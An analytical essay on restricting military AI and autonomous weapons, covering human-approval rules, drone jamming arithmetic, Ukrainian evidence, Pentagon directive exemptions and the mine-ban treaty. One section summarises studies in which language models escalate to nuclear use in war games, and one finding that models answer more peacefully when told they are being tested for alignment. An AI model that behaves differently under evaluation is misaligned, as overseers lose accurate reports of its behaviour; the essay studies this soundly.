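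The substitutes for automatic guns are not much more secure than the guns. The same stalled package includes a request for 1,636 Patriot interceptors, though the White House has asked Congress to make an exception for munitions in the next stopgap budget, according to Defense Daily. Lasers are further off. Hegseth (2026) told the Senate in *On the Department of War Budget Request for Fiscal Year 2027* that American industry could make only a limited number of prototypes.

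The strict rule would affect the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator more directly. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* describes it as software meant to put one operator in charge of many different drones and robotic vehicles. Suppose each drone finds a target every T seconds and the operator needs t seconds to approve a strike. One operator can then keep up with at most T/t drones. If approval takes 20 seconds and each drone finds a target every ten minutes, the limit is 30 drones. If each drone finds a target every minute, the limit is three. In practice the limit would be lower, because targets tend to arrive in bunches. Under the strict rule, one operator could therefore manage many drones on patrol but only a few in a dense battle.

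Jamming is the other weak point. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot ask for approval, so under the strict rule it cannot attack a target it finds for itself. Newsmax's *New Unit to Speed Pentagon's AI Weapons Effort* (2025) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation that reported a Pentagon analysis of the earlier programme. The analysis found that many of the drones would be vulnerable if an enemy jammed satellite navigation and communications, which is likely in a Pacific war. Planners will therefore want drones that can complete an attack without contacting an operator, but the analysis suggests that many of the drones they had could not.

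Both problems shrink if the rule lets a person approve a group of strikes in advance. The orchestrator may suit such a rule because its designers want commanders to give the drones their desired effects, limits, timing and priorities in plain language, and an approval for a group of strikes would have to specify much the same things. If the rule only required a person to authorise the operation as a whole, every grade in the table would be "none".

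### Taiwan, missile defence and Chinese command

In the same testimony, Hegseth said that US forces must be able to operate along the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines, and be so strong there that China would not consider an attack. This posture is too broad to grade until someone turns it into a task, such as sinking enough landing ships to stop an invasion of Taiwan.

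Suppose, again with invented numbers, that doing so takes 200 attacks and the defenders have 400 drones. Jamming cuts off 70% of the drones, so under the strict rule only 120 can attack. If the defenders also have 80 anti-ship missiles, they can still make 200 attacks, and their dependence on unapproved attacks is "none". With 30 missiles they can make only 150, so their dependence is "partial" if sinking fewer ships would still delay the landing and "complete" if it wouldn't. The grade therefore depends as much on missile stocks as on the drones. A looser rule could also change the grade, for instance one that allowed an officer to approve attacks on any landing ship in a stretch of the strait until midnight.

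This kind of defence is also less advanced than people suggest. Newsmax reports that officials have warned China could try to take Taiwan as early as 2027, but the robot boats the Pentagon bought under its earlier programme were unsuited to long-range missions.

Ships depend more clearly on automation to defend themselves against missiles, because their crews have so little time to react. A missile flying just above the waves stays hidden behind the horizon until it is close. If it appears 25 kilometres away and flies at 300 metres a second, the crew has about 83 seconds. At 1,000 metres a second, they have 25. An officer who needs 20 seconds to approve each shot barely has time to deal with one of these faster missiles, and cannot deal with two. Ships already depend on this automation, since navies have had defensive weapons with automatic modes for decades. Much of the software follows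 fixed rules, and nobody would have called it AI when it was new. A limit on large AI models would not affect it, but the strict approval rule would affect it severely.

No defence depends yet on the orbiting interceptors planned for Golden Dome, the United States' missile defence, because nobody has deployed them. The Department of War requested $17.5 billion for Golden Dome in the same package, partly for these interceptors and a command system that connects every sensor to every interceptor. An orbiting interceptor meant to hit a missile while its engines are still burning would have a few minutes at most, so a rule requiring approval for each shot might stop it from working. A president could satisfy a looser rule by approving the defence in advance for a particular crisis.

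In China, the main question is AI's role in command. For years, Chinese military writers have described a future of "intelligentised" warfare, in which software helps commanders sort reports, find targets and issue orders faster than the enemy. A rule requiring human approval would barely affect this use of AI as long as an officer still gave the order. Limits on computing power might affect it, but only by delaying better models. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, saw no evidence that any nuclear state meant to put AI directly into its nuclear command system.

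Those writings show what some Chinese officers hope for, but an outsider should rate China's present dependence as unknown. If American officials overestimate that dependence, they will also overestimate what China gives up by accepting a limit.

### Claimed and shown

People have reason to call a weapon indispensable if they want it and replaceable if they want to restrict it. Most of what the Pentagon has published about autonomous warfare is aims, budget requests and delivery counts. Defense Daily reports, for example, that the Army has delivered nearly 1,500 "launched effects" (small drones launched from aircraft, vehicles or the ground) to 11 divisions and three other units. Like the deliveries to the Middle East, that count does not show that any military plan depends on what was delivered.

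Some signs suggest that dependence is still low. According to an opinion article in Defense One (2026), US forces have no established doctrine for fighting with swarms. The Wall Street Journal reported that in field exercises the software often failed to identify targets or coordinate the vehicles. A commander who has seen these failures will probably keep another way of doing the job.

The most convincing evidence would come from exercises in which the same force does the same task with the function on and then off. Crews need time to practise the manual method beforehand, or the exercise will exaggerate their dependence. Umpires should come from outside the unit, because a unit that wants to keep its software has an incentive to do badly without it. The exercises also need more runs than armies usually want to pay for. A base might stop nine raids out of ten with automatic firing and six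 out of ten without it, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 15% of the time.

Project Agincourt gives the Pentagon a chance to find out which plans depend on a restricted capability. In an October letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, West and Strasiser promised to use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to expand and which to cut. The letter sets no date for operational tests. If the organisers compare drones only with other drones, they will learn which drone is best but not how the force would manage under a restriction. Adding runs in which a human approves each strike would cost little once the troops and targets were in place. The orchestrator competition already measures whether the software reduces operators' workload, and the department plans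 to publish the results.

Operating records are cheaper and come from real conditions. A ship's log may record how often the crew used automatic firing, how often they overruled it, and what they did when it broke down. But crews probably switch to automatic in the worst attacks. If 80% of defences succeed in that mode and 90% succeed under manual control, the software may still be better, because it was used against harder raids. Records from days when the software broke down are more useful, since breakdowns depend less on the severity of the attack.

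Contract terms show how exposed a force is to losing a function. Officials should check whether the supplier must provide a manual mode, how much notice it must give before withdrawing a model, and whether the force may run the software itself. The Pentagon's reliance on Anthropic's Claude in classified systems made such terms a practical concern. Still, a strict contract doesn't prove that anyone needs the product, because an office may have signed for guaranteed service on a tool its staff could quickly do without.

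### Where the tracing goes wrong

The easiest mistake is to count every system that contains AI. A high count helps both sides of the argument, because the armed forces can say that a restriction would cripple them and supporters of the restriction can say that AI has spread everywhere. Asking what each task would lose without the restricted capability removes most systems from the count.

Overlooking a shared model or data link is more dangerous, because it makes dependence look smaller than it is. Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, worries about this in nuclear command. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and many other sensors and networks feed into them or could. Even if a government kept AI out of every nuclear system, AI could still shape the advice the president receives if an analyst had used a language model in an earlier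 report. Shanahan wants such reports to disclose any use of generative AI, and he wants studies to map how AI in conventional systems might influence nuclear decisions.

The same tracing helps with ordinary tasks. A base might have two systems for spotting drones, each of which misses 10% of them. If the misses are independent, both systems miss the same drone only 1% of the time, so each looks like a good substitute for the other. But if both use the same model and its developer withdraws it, the base loses both at once. A planner who graded the systems separately would have rated dependence on the model as "none" for each, when the base's dependence was "complete". Planners should therefore trace the data behind each decision back to its sources and record every model it passes through, including models that belong to another service or a contractor.

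Shanahan considers exercises essential but insufficient, because no simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis. An exercise for a base or a ship can come closer to war, but it will still miss a data link that nobody knew to switch off.

The third error is to treat a future programme as a present capability. Replicator, the drone programme that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group took over, began in 2023 with a promise of thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025. It fell short, and some of the drones on its list were unfinished or only concepts when officials chose them, according to Newsmax. An analyst who counted those drones in 2024 would have overstated what an approval rule took away, because some of them did not yet exist. Ignoring future programmes would also be wrong, because a treaty may still be in force when they deliver. If no unit yet relies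 on the Army's autonomous artillery, its grade under the strict rule is "none" in 2026, but it could be "partial" by 2028 if the Army keeps to its schedule and retires older guns to pay for it.

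## Estimating what a restriction costs and what it gains

Officials can learn from a grade such as "partial" that a restriction would hurt a plan, but they also need to know how much it would hurt and what the country would gain in return. To find out, they have to forecast how the same task would go on the same date with and without the restriction.

A planner can estimate the effects of a restriction with three forecasts: one in which neither side accepts a limit, one in which only the planner's side does, and one in which both do. The difference between the first two is what the planner's side loses by accepting a limit alone. The third forecast adds the rival's lost performance, which may offset some or all of that loss. Fewer accidents and unwanted escalations also count as gains, and some of that benefit remains even if the rival refuses a limit, because a state's own weapons can start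 a fight by mistake.

Each forecast should assume that both forces have adapted as well as they could in the time available. Commanders would revise a plan that lost its software, so comparing today's plan with the same plan minus the software overstates the military loss. An estimate can also overstate the gain by comparing the restriction with careless use of AI, if less burdensome safeguards would have prevented most of the accidents anyway.

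### Attack drones under jamming

A simple formula shows what a human approval rule might cost a force of attack drones, if a person has to approve each strike:

Expected hits = p × min(N × a, K × T / t)

N is the number of drones and a is the share that still have a radio link when they find a target. K is the number of operators, T the length of the attack in seconds, t the seconds an operator needs to approve one strike, and p the chance that an attacking drone hits. N × a drones can transmit a request for approval, and the operators can give K × T / t approvals, so the number of approved strikes is at most the smaller of the two.

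The numbers in this example are invented. A force sends 400 drones under a rule that an operator must approve each strike, and jamming leaves 40% of them with a link. Each of the 20 operators takes 30 seconds per approval, so together they could approve 400 strikes during the ten-minute attack. But only 160 drones can receive approval, and half of the drones that attack hit something, so the force expects 80 hits. Without the rule, the drones that have lost contact would attack as well, and the force would expect 200 hits.

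Adding operators would not help, since eight could handle all 160 requests. The commander could get back to 200 hits by sending 1,000 drones, of which 400 would keep their links and occupy all 20 operators throughout the attack. Operators could also approve the drones in groups before they reach the jamming, if the rule's wording allows it. This would lose few hits, but the person approving would know less about what each drone will strike.

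The loss of 120 hits matters only if the remaining hits are too few to stop the landing. The plan still works under the rule if stopping the landing takes 75 hits, but fails if it takes 150.

### Binding the rival as well

The same rule may have quite different net effects once it also binds the rival's drones. The table covers two imaginary rivals with the same number of operators, approval time and hit probability as the force above. Rival A has 600 drones but poor radio links, so only 30% could transmit a request for approval. Rival B has 200 drones, and 80% keep their links.

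| Who follows the rule | Own hits | Hits by rival A | Difference | Hits by rival B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 | 300 | −100 | 100 | +100 |
| Own side only | 80 | 300 | −220 | 100 | −20 |
| Both sides | 80 | 90 | −10 | 80 | 0 |

If only the force follows the rule, it ends up 120 hits worse off against either rival. If both sides follow it, the force does 90 hits better against rival A than it would with no rule, and 100 hits worse against rival B. The rule disadvantages whichever side relies more on drones that have lost contact.

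Subtracting one column from another assumes that a hit suffered is exactly as bad as a hit made is good. One side's gain is then the other's loss, so a rival that did the same sums would refuse any limit that helped its opponent. But governments may care more about their own ports and crews than about the enemy's. If both governments count a hit suffered as twice as important as a hit made, the shared rule is worth 300 points to the force against rival A, and 30 points to rival A itself. Against rival B, the force would want the rule only if it weighed hits suffered more than six times as heavily as hits made.

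The table leaves out accidents because nobody knows how often they would happen. Officials can instead work out how much the rule would have to reduce the risk of an accident to justify its cost. Say the 600 extra drones cost $50,000 each, or $30 million in all, and an unintended clash would lead to a short war costing $10 billion. Even if the rival ignores the rule, the rule pays for itself once it lowers the chance of such a war by 0.3 percentage points over the drones' service life. That is a modest requirement for a safety rule, but no experiment so far comes close to measuring a difference that small.

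The formula assumes that every drone has the same chance of hitting, whether a pilot or software chose the target, and it would count a strike on a decoy or a bus as a success. It also assumes that requests reach the operators at an even pace and that the enemy does not react. But a rival who knows that the drones need permission has more reason to buy jammers. If jamming cuts the share of drones with a link from 40% to 20%, the force expects only 40 hits. The formula also ignores the possibility that a rival might cheat, which is a matter for verification.

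The formula also leaves out deterrence, which a restriction could strengthen or weaken. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, argues that autonomy may make a threat more credible if a state can show the enemy what its weapons can do, which secrecy makes difficult. But an enemy also needs to believe that it will be safe if it backs down, and it may doubt this if machines could attack before anyone called them off. A restriction could therefore make a threat less credible but reassure the enemy that backing down is safe.

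### What Ukraine shows about guidance

The war in Ukraine provides the best field evidence on what drones gain from steering themselves under jamming. The main source is Kateryna Bondar's report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Bondar reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, so units can often use one or two drones per target where they used to need eight or nine.

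Russian units often protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres, so a pilot steering by hand loses contact with the drone just before it arrives. With the newer systems, the pilot finds a target on the video feed and flips a switch. Software on the drone then tracks the target and flies the last stretch. The drone can lock on from outside the jammed area and no longer needs the pilot once it is inside.

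Interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on Bondar's figures, but the figures do not come from a controlled test. The companies have products to sell, and units may save the better drones for their better pilots or for easier targets. The definition of a "hit" is also generous, since pilots expect the drone to land within a reasonable distance of the target, not necessarily on a tank's weak point.

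The hit rate without guidance is also uncertain. Frontline operators told Bondar that most missions with small, cheap drones succeed only 10–15% of the time, and that highly skilled pilots reach 30–50%. But according to The Christian Science Monitor, a Ukrainian official told Reuters in July 2024 that most units were hitting 30–50% of their targets and that only new pilots had rates as low as 10%. Depending on the figures used, guidance multiplies the hit rate by eight for a novice or by as little as 1.4 for an expert.

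Before many units had drones with AI, the same official predicted that they would hit their targets about 80% of the time. Some people who later quoted 70–80% may therefore have been repeating a common expectation. Euromaidan Press (2025), summarising a Forbes article, contrasts the developers' claim of about 80% with the mixed results a National Guard drone commander described from his unit's own tests.

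According to Breaking Defense (2025), only about 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones that Ukraine ordered in 2024, or roughly one in 200, definitely used AI guidance. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* also describes the AI in both sides' new drones as limited. Some pilots have since come to rely on AI guidance. One told Reuters, in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), that he could not have hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away without it, though this is one pilot's account of a single strike.

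The uncertainty greatly affects the estimated cost of a restriction. One Ukrainian company told Bondar that its guidance module costs $50 to $100. If a plain drone costs $500 (an invented figure) and hits 15% of the time, each hit costs about $3,300. Adding a $100 module and raising the hit rate to 75% lowers the cost to $800. For a skilled pilot who hits 40% of the time without a module, each hit costs $1,250. A ban on guidance would therefore add about $2,500 to the cost of each hit for an army of beginners and $450 for an army of experts, although the second army has also paid to train its pilots.

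Commanders could reduce this uncertainty with a small trial. Since the pilot can choose whether to switch the guidance on, a unit could toss a coin before each flight to decide, and record the results. About 30 flights of each kind would usually be enough to reveal a difference as large as that between 40% and 75%. Although the unit already misses many targets, the trial would make it miss some more, which matters in a war.

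The Ukrainian figures suggest how much a military would lose if self-guidance were banned. A planner should not use them to estimate the loss from a human approval rule, which is a much milder restriction. In Ukraine the pilot normally confirms the target before the software takes over, so even a rule that covered every strike would still allow self-guidance.

How much the approval rule weakens the attack depends on where the drones lose their link. Bondar reports that software in combat recognises targets from about a kilometre away on average. If the jamming starts 300 metres from the target and a drone flies at an assumed 20 metres a second, the operator has 35 seconds to look and decide, just enough for the 30-second approval in the example. Nearly all 400 drones could then attack, as long as they arrived 20 at a time. But Russia also jams much larger areas, including a strip about 60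 kilometres wide along the border. A drone that loses contact at the edge of such an area cannot show its operator a target, so the rule could stop most of the attack.

### How much safety a restriction buys

People who defend an approval rule usually expect the operator to catch the machine's mistakes. The best-known example is from 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported an American nuclear attack and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it had malfunctioned. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, worries that a future officer in Petrov's position might trust the machine. He calls this automation bias, the tendency of people who are overconfident in a system to be less likely to look for its errors.

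Suppose the software in the drone example picks the wrong target 2% of the time (again an invented figure). If 400 drones attack freely, they make eight mistakes. Under the rule, only 160 attack and the software makes about three mistakes, of which alert operators might catch half. If the operators approve everything, the rule still prevents about five mistakes, but only because fewer drones attack. Sending 1,000 drones to restore the lost hits would then bring the number of mistakes back to eight.

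Evidence on whether AI makes war more likely is much more limited than the evidence from Ukraine. Horowitz points out that armed forces have put too little AI into their nuclear systems for anyone to measure its effect there. Researchers have instead asked language models to lead imaginary countries or advise real ones in a crisis. Their results are relevant to restrictions on AI that advises or commands, but cannot be used to estimate how often a drone will attack the wrong ship.

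Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then chose what to do from a list of 30 actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). No model chose any of the eight actions that involved giving something up. All-out nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule Payne had added to imitate accidents, which occasionally replaced a player's move with a more extreme one. In both of those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a drastic move that stopped short of total war.

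Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

The rules of the game also encouraged escalation. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. A model that kept escalating may have been playing to win. Payne says that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all of his findings, and the companies have since released newer models.

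No humans played Payne's games, which is the biggest gap in estimating what a restriction gains. A rule that keeps AI out of a crisis leaves the decisions to humans, so the gain is the difference between what the models do and what humans would do. Human leaders have not used a nuclear weapon since 1945, but that record is not directly comparable because they were not competing for territory under the games' rules.

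*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much less escalation in a much larger experiment. The researchers gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, varied the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8% and 23% of the time, and nearly all of these choices were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9%, but was also the most likely not to escalate at all. The answers were unstable. When the researchers asked a model the same escalation question five times, shuffling the order of the options, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time.

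In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) told nine models that they were advising the only nuclear power in a board game, that their leaders expected to win, and that the opponent could not retaliate. Each run consisted of one decision, and each model had 30 runs for each combination of scenario and language. Five models launched in most runs in every language. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese runs. When its side was winning, it launched in 40% of English runs, but adding an instruction to do all its reasoning in English raised this to 93%. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, the rate was 37%.

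GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments. It launched at least 93% of the time in Touchent's experiment and used nuclear weapons in 64% of its games in Payne's, but it threatened or used them in no more than 23% of its answers in the experiment by Jensen and colleagues. The figures are not directly comparable, because a long game offers more chances to escalate than a single question does. Still, they differ by tens of percentage points for the same model, and the example of the imaginary drone force required detecting a difference of 0.3.

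Tests may also make models look safer than they are. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Half of the 12,800 prompts began with a sentence stating that the model was being tested for alignment with human values. That sentence lowered the average score from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's score fell. It also made their answers depend less on whether the war would succeed. An official who clears an AI adviser based on an openly labelled safety test might therefore underestimate both the risk and the gain from a restriction. However, the scenarios had no military detail, so neither average is strong evidence of how models would answer in a real headquarters.

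If wording matters this much, better wording might replace a restriction. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) tested this in a 14-day simulated war game in which a small model, Mistral-7B, played all eight countries. Telling the model to think about de-escalation before it acted cut the average escalation score by 57%. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by up to 48%. The de-escalation prompt also reduced nuclear actions from roughly six over ten games to none.

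On those results, a restriction should get credit only for reducing the danger that a sensible prompt would leave. But ten games per setting with one small model is weak evidence. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the countries achieved anything else, so a country that simply disarmed would have scored well. Touchent's results suggest, too, that an instruction that makes one model less aggressive may have no effect on another.

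### Why the estimates lean

Elbaum and Panter, both at the Council on Foreign Relations, based their game on one that Rivera and colleagues published in 2024, in which five older models all tended to escalate. They concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses the 2024 experiment, among others, to argue that nobody could realistically enforce an arms control agreement if armed forces deployed these models today. Both conclusions go well beyond what a few simulated games can support.

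A service that wants a weapon has reason to plan for the largest raid and the heaviest jamming, because then nothing else will do the job. Campaigners for a limit have reason to assume good radio links and plentiful substitutes. In the drone example, the two sides need to disagree only about the share of drones that will keep their links. The rule leaves 40 hits if that share is 20%, as the service might estimate, and 160 if it is 80%, as the campaigners might. If the task needs 150 hits, both sides can use the formula correctly and still disagree about whether the rule is fatal or harmless.

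Secrecy makes it hard to tell who is right. An enemy that knew what share of drones keep their links could work out how much jamming it needs, so a force has good reason to classify that figure. Ukrainian officials, for example, refused to discuss how their long-range drones navigate. But secrecy can also hide tests in which the weapon did badly and near misses that would support the case for a limit. Outsiders then have to rely on what manufacturers and officials choose to tell them. Estimates of the rival's losses are even less reliable, because the rival hides its figures and may exaggerate what it can do.

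Even people with no stake in the outcome can be wrong in a predictable direction. Horowitz describes a cycle in which users first expect too much of a new technology and later, after it has improved, trust it too little. In the first period they will overstate the loss from a restriction because they overrate the system. They will also be slower to notice its mistakes, so they may understate the gain. Later they can make the opposite errors. The Pentagon's swarm software is probably in the first period, given its failures in field exercises.

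An analyst can limit the bias by asking the service and its critics for each input, with the evidence behind it, before anyone calculates a result, because people can skew a number more easily when they know what answer it will produce. Someone who has access to the classified test records, but doesn't work for the service that wants the weapon, should then check the most important inputs. In the drone example, doubling the approval time to a minute does not change the result, because the operators could still approve 200 strikes and only 160 drones can request approval. Moving the share of drones with a link from 20% to 80% changes the result by 120 hits, so the force would learn more from a week of flying against jammers than from timing its operators.

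## Writing scope, exemptions and delays into the restriction

An approval rule may prevent most of an attack drone force's hits under one wording and very few under another, so drafters can sometimes keep a military plan workable by changing a few words. They can limit what a system is able to do, or only what people do with it. They can require approval for each strike or once for a whole operation, exempt particular tasks, places or targets, and delay the date the limit takes effect. Most changes that help the plan also weaken the limit, and drafters should know by how much before they offer one.

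### Abilities and uses

A ship's defensive gun may have a manual mode and an automatic one. A limit on capability would require the navy to remove the automatic mode, while a limit on use would let the navy keep it but forbid crews to switch it on except in specified cases, such as a missile attack. The limit on use is much better for military plans that rely on the automatic mode, because the ship can still defend itself when it has to. But a crew could break that limit by turning a switch, whereas a navy that had removed the mode would need time to reinstall the software, test it and retrain people. Drafters can reduce this weakness by requiring a lock on the automatic mode that only the captain can open and that records each opening.

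Armies lose little by accepting a limit on a capability if it is narrow enough. The ban on blinding lasers covers weapons that blind people permanently but permits "dazzlers", which blind them temporarily. Dazzlers have much the same effect on a battlefield, so armies gave up little, and CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) lists this among the reasons the ban has held. The nearest equivalent for drones is a rule that restricts software's role in choosing targets but not in steering. Ukrainian pilots, who normally pick the target before the software takes over, could keep nearly all the benefits of guidance.

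AI may also be the wrong thing to limit. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that some autonomous weapons use no AI. A limit on AI would not cover these weapons. A limit on autonomous attack would, but it would also cover the automatic defences on ships, which drafters might then have to exempt.

### How much one approval covers

A person stays closest to the decision when they must approve each strike. Approving a whole operation disrupts the military plan far less, but the person who approves it may not know which targets the weapons will hit, or when and where.

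Approval for a group of strikes can be nearly as strict as the first or nearly as loose as the second, depending on the types of target, the area, the time and the number of attacks that it covers. The effect of time is the easiest to calculate. In this example, which uses invented numbers, an officer lets drones attack landing craft in a stretch of sea during a 12-hour battle. Each time she gives approval, she checks the area and tells the drones to leave every civilian boat in it alone. Two more civilian boats arrive every hour and stay. The software has a 1% chance per hour of attacking any boat she has not yet seen. If each approval lasts T hours, a new boat goes unseen for T/2 hours on average, so for the 24 boats that arrive:

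Expected attacks on civilian boats = 24 × T/2 × 1% = 0.12 × T

That comes to 0.02 with ten-minute approvals, 0.12 with hourly ones, and 1.44 with one approval for the whole battle. The calculation assumes she recognises every civilian boat when she looks, which is optimistic.

Short approvals can interrupt an attack, because they expire if jamming stops the officer from renewing them. If jamming usually lasts 40 minutes, ten-minute approvals would stop the attack for at least half an hour each time. A better clause would set two time limits instead of one. It would require the officer to check the area every ten minutes while she has contact, and let her last approval stand for an hour if she loses contact. The drones could then keep fighting through most of the jamming, and the risk to civilian boats would rise only during the jamming.

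### Exemptions in the American directive

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, dates from 2012 and was revised in January 2023. It does not ban any of these weapons, but it requires engineers to design them so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A military service that wants an autonomous weapon must also win approval from a panel of senior officials before development and again before fielding.

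Several kinds of weapon do not have to go through that senior review. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) lists these:

- supervised weapons that defend a base and its personnel against sudden or very large attacks, if they fire only at materiel (equipment, as opposed to people)
- weapons that defend a ship, aircraft or vehicle with people on board
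- supervised weapons that defend drones and robotic vehicles on operations, again only against materiel
- weapons that use non-lethal means other than physical force against materiel

"Supervised" here means that an operator can intervene to stop the weapon, a much weaker requirement than approving each shot. The hypothetical base with too few operators would have no trouble under this policy.

These are mostly exemptions for particular tasks. They protect the plans that a strict rule would harm most, since people defending themselves have the least time to decide. They also weaken the limit considerably. In the Pentagon's 2027 drone budget, a rule requiring approval for each strike would affect $35.8 billion of spending, including $14.4 billion for defence against enemy drones. Exempting that defence would remove about 40% of the affected spending from the rule.

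Tasks are also easy to redescribe. A swarm on its way to attack a port might destroy a radar that was tracking it, and its commander could call this defending deployed drones. He could say the same about the next radar, and about the missile battery beside the port. An exemption for bases is safer, because a base does not move and an outsider can see whether the guns around it have moved. The exemption for drones would be narrower if it covered only attacks on things that had already fired at them.

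The 2023 policy also lets the deputy defense secretary waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need", as Breaking Defense reported. Unlike an exemption, which has to anticipate the case, a waiver can cover an emergency that no drafter foresaw, but it makes the strength of the limit depend on the official who can grant it. The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* makes waivers a little more burdensome by regulating how Congress is notified of them.

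It is hard to say how much the review has restrained weapons development. Breaking Defense quoted a Pentagon statement that implied no weapon had yet needed to go through it, although later statements were more ambiguous. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that met the conditions for review, or every such weapon had received a waiver. The prospect of a demanding review may have discouraged proposals, in which case the policy was working, or the exemptions may have covered everything anyone wanted to build. Officials could settle the question by publishing how many weapons were reviewed, waived or exempted, without naming them.

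The text may soon change, if it has not already. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the policy every year. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the department met it. The memorandum also calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth a week later to ask what would happen to the existing safeguards, which include limits on where a weapon may operate and a way to stop it.

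Gallego's best argument is military. If an American weapon killed civilians in an allied country, the ally might close its bases or airspace to US forces, and an enemy who knew this could trick a hastily tested weapon into causing such an incident. A military service that avoids the review to save a year may therefore lose access to the base its plan depends on. Gallego doesn't estimate how likely this is, but he asked the department whether it had done so.

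The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, would regulate autonomous weapons mainly by what they target. In a working paper for the UN talks, the ICRC (2026) recommended prohibiting those that target people directly and restricting the rest to "military objectives by nature". The phrase covers things such as tanks, warships and military radars, but not a house or bridge that becomes a lawful target because of how an army uses it.

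A rule like this would leave much of the defence of Taiwan intact. Drones could attack a landing ship without approval, even one full of soldiers, because it is military by nature, but they would need approval to attack a civilian ferry carrying the same soldiers. It is sensible to require a human decision for the ferry, because the software would have to determine what it was doing as well as recognise its shape. The risk for the defenders is that the invader would respond by using more ferries.

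### The Korean exception

Drafters can also exempt a place. The United States asked for this in September 1997, when governments met in Oslo to finish a treaty banning antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close. American plans for defending South Korea relied on mines to slow a North Korean attack, so the United States wanted to keep using them there. It also wanted a delay of several years and permission to keep the antipersonnel mines that protect its anti-tank mines from enemy soldiers. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign.

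The request was defensible. Seoul is close to the border, where soldiers watch the minefields and civilians have little reason to enter them. An exemption for a place is also easier to verify than one for a task, because it is hard to lie about where a minefield is. With the exemption, the treaty would have bound a major military power everywhere outside Korea.

But Korea was where the United States most expected to need the mines. An exemption there would have left the main American plan nearly untouched and required the United States to give up mines mainly where it needed them less. If every other state with a dangerous neighbour had also received an exemption, the treaty would have applied mostly to states that had no need of mines. The treaty allowed no reservations, so a government had to accept the whole text or stay out.

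Before negotiations begin, a drafter can check how much an exemption would leave restricted by listing the situations in which the force expects to use the weapon and marking those the exemption covers. If a force expects to use autonomous attack in ten situations and the exemption covers nine, the limit applies to only one. Weighting each situation by the harm an attack might cause would improve the test, because the one still restricted may be an attack on a crowded city, which could make the limit worth having anyway.

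Without an exemption, a state that relies on a weapon may delay joining a treaty that bans it, as Finland did with the mine ban treaty. Finland has a border of about 1,300 kilometres with Russia, which never joined, and at first it stayed out too. It joined in 2012, after giving its army time to prepare other weapons for the same work, and destroyed its mines. In effect, it gave itself a phase-in of more than a decade, which worked by the standards of the time.

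After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the countries along Russia's border reconsidered how they would stop an invading army. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines, in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Finland still had its substitutes for mines. They had seemed good enough against the threat planners imagined in 2012 but no longer did, so the army became more dependent on mines even though the weapons had not changed.

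The treaty's rules for leaving probably affected when the five countries withdrew. A state must give six months' notice, and if it is at war when that period ends, it stays bound until the war is over. The clause is meant to keep governments from dropping the ban when they are tempted to use mines. It also gives a government that fears war a reason to leave in peacetime, because it would be too late to leave once war began. A clause suspending the ban for a state under invasion might have kept all five in the treaty, but it would have permitted mines in the wars where armies lay most of them.

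Drafters of AI limits face a harder version of the same choice. Finland cannot rebuild a stock of mines overnight, but a force that still has its old software could return to automatic firing within hours. That force has less need to withdraw early and would gain more from an emergency clause in a crisis, so its rival would have less reason to trust the limit.

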